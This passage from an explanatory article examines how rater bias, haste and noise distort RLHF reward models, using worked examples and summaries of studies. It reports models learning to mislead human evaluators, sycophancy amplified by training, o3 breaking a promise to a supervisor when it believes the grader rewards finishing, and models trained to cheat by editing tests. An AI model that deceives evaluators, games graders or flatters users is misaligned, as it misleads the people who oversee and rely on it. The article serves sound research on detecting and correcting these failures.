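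Random flips multiply the signal by 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of labels flipped, which helps explain why the losses accelerate. Going from 10% to 20% flipped lowers this factor from 0.8 to 0.6, a loss of one quarter of the remaining signal. Going from 40% to 50% lowers it from 0.2 to 0, a loss of all the remaining signal.

Gao and colleagues report that different types of noise did similar harm at the same noise rate. But they tested only random label flips, flips that were more likely when two answers were close in quality, and random errors in each answer's score. None of these favoured long or confident answers, so the finding doesn't apply to raters who do.

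In a more recent test, Wang and colleagues had a reward model pick the best of 20 answers from a language model, then asked GPT-5 whether the pick was better than the language model's default answer.

| Model and task | No extra flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
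| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |

Three of the four rows hold up well. The exception is the dialogue test with Qwen, where the reward model's picks lost to the default answer even though fewer than half of the labels had been flipped. But the original labels already contained mistakes. If 30% of them were wrong, flipping 40% at random would leave 46% wrong, and the learned gaps would be tiny. A small model with limited data could easily lose them.

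### Systematic errors become part of the reward

Suppose now that raters respond to the length of an answer as well as its quality. Let q be the difference in quality between A and B, c the difference in length, and w the weight that raters give to length. They choose A with probability

sigmoid(q + w × c).

The reward model is trained only on the experts' choices, and the reward that best predicts those choices is quality plus w times length, where w is the weight the experts give to length. The model therefore ranks a longer, worse answer above a better one whenever w times the difference in length exceeds the difference in quality.

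In the apixaban example, suppose the correct dose is worth 1 to raters and each extra hundred words is worth 0.5. If the answer with the wrong dose is 300 words longer, the gap is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and raters pick the correct answer only 38% of the time.

Collecting more labels narrows the margin of error around the wrong value. After 100 labels on comparisons like this one, the estimated gap is −0.5, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.4. After 10,000 labels, the margin is ±0.04. A lab that looked only at the margin would conclude that its data was getting better.

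A bias towards longer answers does harm mainly in comparisons where the shorter answer is better.

### Confident answers and hidden mistakes

Confidence seems to be a particularly misleading cue. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models answer the same kinds of request in different tones. Crowdworkers, who couldn't see the instructions about tone, marked which answers contained factual errors. The researchers then carefully checked a sample themselves.

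| Tone of the answer | Share with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Share with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The order of the tones is reversed between the two columns. Crowdworkers thought the assertive answers were the most accurate, but the researchers found them the least accurate. Some of the difference has a benign cause, because cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

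Hosking and colleagues' percentages are consistent with samples of only 50 to 60 answers per tone, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could be chance. They also admit that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. The difference between 2.2% and 24.6% for assertive answers is much harder to explain away.

The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and typically made more than £13 an hour, which works out at under three minutes per pair. In that time they had to read both answers and look for several kinds of error. The study didn't vary the time, so it can't show how much a slower pace would have helped.

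Noticing an error improves a label only if the rater also lets it affect their choice. A separate group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of answers from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered these scores the most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. Crowdworkers also preferred longer answers, up to the point where the answers became repetitive.

Programmers do better than this, but they miss errors too. For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues asked 12 people with programming experience, nearly all students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with human answers from Stack Overflow, a programming site. The participants could run code and search most of the web. Each got through about five questions in 20 minutes, or about four minutes per comparison.

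The participants failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of comparisons, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. About 63% would be expected to be wrong if correctness had played no part in their choices, because ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions wrongly. Seven of the 12 participants said that thorough, logical-sounding explanations had persuaded them.

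Still, they preferred the human answer in 65% of comparisons and rated the human answers as more correct on average. A reward model trained on these choices would probably learn to favour the human answers overall, but go wrong on some of the thorough but mistaken ones. The study found no significant link between missing an error and knowing less about the topic, but a sample of 12 people could easily have been too small to detect one.

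### When generalists tip the balance

Two groups of raters can be equally accurate overall and still produce very different reward models. The generalists from the earlier example are right 65% of the time on average, but only 30% of the time when the worse answer is unusually fluent. If they were right 65% of the time on every kind of comparison, the reward model would learn a gap of ln(0.65 / 0.35), or about 0.62, in favour of the right answer. Instead, it learns a gap of ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of the wrong answer when the worse answer is unusually fluent, and a gap of 1.39 in favour of the right answer on ordinary comparisons, where the generalists are right 80% of the time.

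Adding physicians can restore the order. Suppose that physicians are right 85% of the time on misleading comparisons too, and that generalists supply a share g of the labels. The share of correct labels on these comparisons is then

0.85 × (1 − g) + 0.30 × g = 0.85 − 0.55g.

This falls below one half once g exceeds 0.35 / 0.55, or about 64%.

In the invented project, generalists supply 40% of the 2,000 weekly labels. On misleading comparisons, 63% of the labels are correct and the learned gap is 0.53 in favour of the right answer, compared with 1.73 if physicians supplied every label. If the lab doubles its order to 4,000 and the vendor can't find more physicians, generalists supply 70% of the labels. Only 46.5% of the labels on misleading comparisons are then correct, and the learned gap is 0.14 in favour of the wrong answer. The gap starts to favour the wrong answer when the order exceeds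 3,300 comparisons a week.

Overall label quality is a poor indicator of bias in the reward model. Doubling the number of labels ordered lowers the share of correct labels from 77% to 71%, but it reverses the reward model's preference on 30% of comparisons. Someone who checked only the share of correct labels might accept that drop in exchange for twice as much data.

The 64% threshold depends on the invented accuracy figures. If haste cuts the physicians' accuracy on these items to 77%, the order reverses when generalists supply 57% of the labels. If the generalists are right on 40% of misleading comparisons instead of 30%, the threshold rises to 78%. If they are right on more than half, no share of generalist labels can reverse the order.

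The calculation also assumes that the lab pools all the labels without recording who gave them, that both groups see the same mix of comparisons, and that there is enough data to learn from. The biggest assumption is that the reward model can tell the misleading comparisons from the rest, at least by detecting that one answer is much more fluent. A model that could assess medical accuracy but not fluency would treat all the comparisons alike and learn the average gap of 0.62 in the right direction. Such a model seems unlikely, because fluency is much easier to detect than a wrong dose.

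A reward model also starts from a language model that already contains a lot of knowledge, perhaps including the dosing rule for apixaban. This knowledge could protect it against a small number of wrong labels. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and that only the best annotations can improve them. If so, training a good reward model on generalists' labels could make it worse.

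### Random errors in one subject

Random errors do more harm when most of them fall in specialist subjects. Suppose raters guess so often on cardiology questions that 40% of those labels are flipped, compared with 5% on everyday questions. A true reward gap of 2 then shrinks to 0.31 on cardiology questions but only to 1.68 on everyday ones.

Suppose the reward model has learned, mostly from everyday questions, to add 0.5 for a much longer answer, and it applies this bonus to every subject. On an everyday question, a short correct answer still scores 1.18 higher than a long incorrect one, but in cardiology it scores 0.19 lower. The raters who judged cardiology may have had no preference for length, but their guesses reduced the reward for correct cardiology answers so much that a length bias learned mostly from other questions could outweigh it.

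With many cardiology labels, the model could learn not to score cardiology answers higher for being longer. But subjects with few experts usually have the fewest labels.

In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) simulated raters whose skill varied in this way. One virtual body had to learn to walk and another to balance a pole, using feedback from four artificial teachers. Each teacher judged reliably in one region of the task and almost at random far from it. The walker earned an average reward of 259 when the program picked a teacher at random for each comparison, and 890 when it always picked the teacher who knew that region best.

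For the pole, the average rose from 396 to 756, but the results varied so much over five runs that the size of the gain is very uncertain. The researchers also told the program exactly how reliable each teacher was on every comparison, which no vendor knows. The experiment shows how much random errors can hurt performance when they are concentrated outside each teacher's expertise, but it does not cover teachers who share a bias.

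### Inconsistent raters who lean one way

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that inconsistent raters can lean in one direction, though labs often treat them as a source of random error. The researchers analysed a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100, and counted how often the same person's scores for two similar requests differed by at least 15 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to nearly the same request in different words.

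The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. When the researchers removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests.

The 18.6% figure is not an error rate, because nobody established which verdicts were right. The scale may also exaggerate the pattern. Someone who scores nearly everything above 90 can't disagree with themselves by 15 points, so severe raters will tend to look consistent. The study did not compare experts with non-experts. Demographic, psychological and behavioural traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

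But if inconsistent raters are in fact more lenient, a safety reward model trained on all the raters would be more permissive than one trained only on the consistent ones, and adding more raters of the same kind wouldn't change that. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out the inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

### Can a small bias do unlimited damage?

In theory, a tiny bias in people's behaviour can lead a system to infer a very wrong reward, as Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Their proof requires the bias to fall exactly on the actions that the system happens to observe, which they consider unlikely in practice.

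Their main result is more reassuring. Suppose that making an option more rewarding never makes people less likely to choose it, along with some further mathematical conditions. The average squared error in the reward is then at most

(2 / k) × D,

where D measures how far people's real behaviour departs from what the system assumes, and k measures how sharply their behaviour depends on the reward. Halving the mismatch therefore halves the upper limit on the squared error. Tests with simulated biases and with human players of a simple moon-landing game fitted this picture.

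The theorem is about people who demonstrate a task, so it applies only by analogy to raters who compare two answers. A limit on the error also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking when two answers are close in quality. If the reward model gives the longer answer an undeserved bonus of just 0.1, that answer will score higher whenever the shorter one is better by less than 0.1.

### Correcting the reward model

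If a lab knows how its raters are biased, it can allow for the bias during training. Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that this matters a great deal. A program that inferred people's goals from their behaviour did much worse when it wrongly treated their mistakes as random than when it used a correct model of their irrationality. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward nearby because they don't see a larger one further on. A program that assumes they saw both will infer that they prefer the small one.

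Standard reward modeling involves a similar assumption about raters. If a lab could measure the weight w that its raters give to length, it could include length as a separate term in training and then drop that term when scoring answers. But measuring w requires comparisons in which the better answer is already known, and an expert would have to supply them.

Wang and colleagues offer a correction for random flips. For a label that favours A, it replaces the usual penalty with

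−ln[(exp(d) + a) / (exp(d) + 1)], where a = e / (1 − e),

d is the gap in the model's scores and e is the lab's estimate of the flip rate. With a = 0, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty. With a larger a, labels that strongly contradict the model have almost no influence on training. In the summary task with 40% of labels flipped, the correction raised the Llama model's win rate from 69.1% to 77.5%. The lab can even overestimate the flip rate without losing the theoretical guarantee.

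This guarantee requires fewer than half of the labels to be wrong on every kind of comparison. On the misleading comparisons, 70% of the generalists' labels are wrong. Once the reward model has learned to prefer the fluent answer, the physicians' labels contradict it most, so the correction would reduce those labels' influence.

The same danger applies to a method in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024). The method ranks comparisons by how strongly reward models favour the recorded choice. Training a new reward model on the bottom 20% made it perform worse on test data, and flipping those labels made it perform better. This is good evidence that many of those labels conflicted with the rest of the data. But if the same kind of raters labelled the test data, the result can't show that the minority was wrong. On a question about heart drugs, the method might flip the one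 cardiologist's label to match the dermatologists' labels.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) comes closer to the problem of biased raters because, in its experiments, the chance of a label being flipped depended on the content of the comparison. Standard methods lost accuracy quickly as flips became more common. A method that learned to predict which labels had been flipped lost less accuracy, and it recovered the relationship between flips and a feature based on length. This is promising, but the researchers created the flips artificially. A real rater's habits may be harder to infer without correct answers to compare them with.

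Another option is to remove the cue from the training data. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, found that differences in length between the preferred and rejected answers distorted their legal reward models. Adding data with balanced lengths helped considerably. The best version, which also used general preference data, improved by up to 25.6 percentage points. AI judges supplied the labels, and most of the untrained models favoured shorter answers, so this bias didn't come from raters who like long ones. Balancing lengths doesn't correct for confidence, tidy formatting or other cues that the lab hasn't thought to balance.

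### Experts and non-experts on the same answers

The most direct evidence would come from training one reward model on experts' labels and another on non-experts' labels for the same comparisons, then testing both on questions with known answers. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this.

The REALM experiments by Ghiasvand and colleagues are among the closest evidence. Their method did best in all 12 tests on three datasets labeled by crowdworkers of very mixed quality. But these were classification tasks, and the researchers did not compare people with and without specialist training.

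Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* that human annotators agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time, and a group of AI annotators about 64%. They did not train separate reward models on the two sets of labels to measure the effect of this difference. They also built a toy problem with eight prompts, eight possible answers and perfect labels, and the reward model was still flawed, which they attribute to gaps in the data and disturbances during training. Anyone comparing experts with non-experts would therefore have to train several reward models on each set of labels to make sure that any difference came from the raters.

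MultiPref already provides public data for part of this experiment. Researchers could train one reward model on its crowdworkers' labels and another on its experts' labels, though they would need a separate test with reliable answers.

Developers who do hire experts may have no second group to compare them with. For *MedGUIDE* (2025), a test of clinical decision-making, six medical experts scored 500 multiple-choice questions on five clinical criteria. The researchers trained a reward model on those scores and used it to rate the remaining 15,500 questions. If the six experts shared a bias on one of the criteria, the model could have repeated it in all 15,500 ratings.

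## Whether trained models learn to exploit raters' mistakes

If the reward model overrates some kind of wrong answer, training will lead the policy to give that kind more often, so a small bias in the labels can become a large one in the policy's behaviour.

### How a small gap grows

Besides rewarding high scores, RLHF usually penalises the policy for moving far from the model it started as. If the training worked perfectly, it would change the probability of each answer according to this rule:

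new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × r),

where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of optimisation. A weaker penalty for moving away means a larger β.

Suppose that before this training the policy answers the apixaban question correctly 80% of the time and gives a fluent answer with the wrong dose the other 20%. In the invented project, the reward model trained on an order of 2,000 comparisons a week scored the right answer 0.53 higher than the wrong one on such questions. The reward model trained on an order of 4,000 a week, filled mostly by generalists, scored the wrong answer 0.14 higher.

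| Strength of optimisation (β) | Wrong answers, 2,000 comparisons a week | Wrong answers, 4,000 comparisons a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 20 | Almost none | 80% |

With the larger order, only 53.5% of the labels favoured the wrong answer, but strong optimisation makes the policy give that answer 80% of the time. With the smaller order, the same training almost eliminates the mistake.

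A lab can also leave the policy unchanged, have it write several answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score. If the wrong answer scores higher than the right one by any amount, the lab keeps a wrong answer whenever at least one appears. If each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, this happens in 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, of sets of ten answers.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this result. Training makes a trait more common if, among the starting model's answers, those with the trait have a higher value of e^(β × r) on average. They apply this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with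 public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

The experiment doesn't trace the higher scores to particular raters. A reward model may also score agreement too highly because it can't identify the right answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that training would similarly amplify biases caused by the rater's state during labelling, and proposes an audit to detect them.

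Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a penalty from the score of every response that agrees with a false belief. In the apixaban example, a penalty of 0.14 would keep the wrong answer at 20%. But the lab would need a reliable way to recognise the wrong dose, and if it had one, it could have corrected the labels. The team did not test the correction by training a model.

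### How hard a lab can push

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a lab optimises too hard. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They treated its scores as the truth and used its choices to train smaller reward models. As they optimised harder against a small model, the true score of the answers rose, peaked and then fell. When they picked the best of many answers, the true gain followed the formula

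gain = d × (a − b × d),

where d measures how far the answers have moved from the starting policy's usual behaviour (the square root of a quantity called KL divergence). The constant a describes how quickly answers improve at first, and b how quickly the reward model's flaws catch up. The gain peaks at d = a / 2b, and at twice that distance it has disappeared.

These labels contained no mistakes, because the large model always chose the answer it scored higher. The small models were still flawed because they had limited data and capacity. A policy can therefore exploit a reward model even if every rater was right.

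Gao and colleagues also show that normally distributed noise in a reward model's scores, if unrelated to the true reward, can't explain the fall. With only that kind of error, optimisation would improve the answers less than the scores indicated but would never make them worse. This fits the difference between random and systematic label errors, although noise in scores is not the same as noise in labels.

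More data reduced the problem in these experiments, which might seem to justify ordering as many labels as possible. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate how much the extra labels help. They find that the best achievable gain grows roughly in line with

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the policy may move from its starting point, again measured by KL divergence. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, increasing the order from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 11%.

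The pattern held when random noise flipped about a third of the labels. But a large reward model again supplied the labels, none of the errors were systematic, and the team selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. These results suggest that a lab gains little by hurrying its raters to get ten times as many labels, and it could lose more than it gains if haste adds a systematic bias.

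### Wen's experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether trained models also fool people, using models with about 7 billion parameters trained on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem (34 on average).

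The team trained the reading model in two ways. One used a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments. The other used a general reward model trained on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

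Other people then judged answers from before and after this training, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, the team used the freelancing site Upwork to hire 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept 35 after a practice round. They had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. For the programming task, the team kept 10 of 20 recruits, mainly computer science or electronic engineering students with experience in Python. They had ten minutes per answer and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

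| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the model's answers after it was trained, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. When training used the task-specific reward model, evaluators judged the answers less accurately than they would have by guessing at random.

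Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540), so the evaluators had not become lazier. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, which means the result was not caused by a few gullible people.

The starting model's arguments for wrong answers were often poor. For instance, some began by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and included more convincing made-up evidence, such as economic statistics that were not in the passage. Its wrong programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' tests. One such program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's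 tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers and on the full set of programming tests. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem. A detection method based on a model's internal activity did little better than chance at spotting the misleading programs, although it had been nearly perfect on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code.

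The experiment shows that a trained model can fool hurried people, but it does not test whether training on hurried people's verdicts teaches a model to do so. No model was trained on the three-minute verdicts, and the verdicts used to train the task-specific reward model came from people with no time limit.

### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it.

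The policy was missing most of the story too, because the code cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to fewer than 500. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified about 86% to 88% of the questions as no longer answerable with certainty. When they repeated the original training, the policy learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

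They then gave both models the whole story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the policy write its argument before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. They also found no reward hacking, which they define as the reward going up while accuracy goes down.

Chandna and colleagues' results don't support their claim that the missing text alone caused the reward hacking. When they removed the text again but kept the newer model and the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and the reward hacking did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly. The reward hacking may have depended on the older model, or on choosing an answer before arguing for it, and they did not test those changes separately.

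The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the models' programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged the dense programs that evaluators found hard to read, but Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task.

Wen's team replied that the restrictions were deliberate and realistic. People with little time can't check every answer against a long document, so the team hid the passage from the reward model to imitate them. The team added that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. It still considers the misleading behaviour unintended, but accepts that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

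The point about hurried people is reasonable, but the paper did not mention hiding the passage, and its evaluators could see the text that the reward model could not. The reply about shortened inputs is weaker, because although a company may well cut a long document to save money, it would probably fix the problem before training if it noticed that seven out of eight questions had become unanswerable.

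The retest covered only one of the three settings and had no human evaluators, so it can't show whether people would find the repaired model's wrong answers unusually convincing. A model could become more accurate overall and still make its remaining mistakes harder to spot.

### What the retest leaves standing

Chandna and colleagues dispute that ordinary RLHF would produce a model like the one from the original training, but not that people accepted more wrong answers after that training.

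Before the training, evaluators with three minutes to read gave the wrong verdict on more than 40% of the starting model's answers, although the task required no specialist knowledge. A 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,750 words, which takes 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The time limit probably caused many of the mistakes, but no group worked without one for comparison. The team also counted "not sure" as a rejection, so some of these errors came from evaluators who declined to guess.

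The faulty reward model is an extreme example of a judge that can't check the facts. If all the labels on apixaban came from dermatologists who didn't know the dosing rule, training would strongly reward the policy for sounding sure, whether or not it got the dose right.

Real projects are rarely that bad, because raters can look up the dose and some of them are cardiologists. The policy may also have learned the correct dose already, whereas the policy in Wen's study usually had no way to find the correct answer. The retest suggests that a policy can become much more accurate when it has the facts and the reward model can check them. But if accuracy improved everywhere else, a lab could overlook the questions on which most raters accept a fluent wrong answer.

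### When users' approval misled OpenAI

Something similar happened in a released product in April 2025, though the feedback came from users, not hired raters. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, the model began to flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

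The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that these clicks sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Its assessment was early and covered several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't establish how much the clicks contributed.

OpenAI's standard evaluations before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. These users were unlikely to object to a bias that similar users' clicks had rewarded. A lab that used the same kind of hurried or mismatched raters for both training and testing would have the same problem.

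### Models that work out what the grader wants

A model can exploit raters' mistakes just by learning which features earn high scores. A more capable model might also form beliefs about who or what is scoring it, and act on them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training.

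The researchers gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs by training them on thousands of invented documents. For example, one copy learned that the automated grader preferred single quotation marks in code while users preferred double ones, and the other learned the reverse. If each copy leans towards the style it believes the grader prefers, the model puts the grader ahead of users. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, this tendency was generally stronger in the late version of o3 than in the early one.

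They also tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. The model could then keep the promise or break it to finish the task. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
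|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise about 87% of the time even before it learned anything from the documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. They showed that it would keep the promise if it thought the grader cared.

Measured the same way, the effect was larger in models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. On one coding-style choice, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

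The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the graders were automated. It doesn't show that a model will learn to infer how tired or poorly qualified its human raters are. But a model that did could exploit weaknesses that never appeared in its preference data. For example, it might be less careful about doses when it predicted that a generalist with two minutes would check them than when it predicted that a cardiologist would.

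A lab could adapt the method to test whether a model exploits raters' mistakes. It could teach one copy of the model that cardiologists grade its medical answers and another that hurried generalists do, then compare how often each copy gets the dose wrong.
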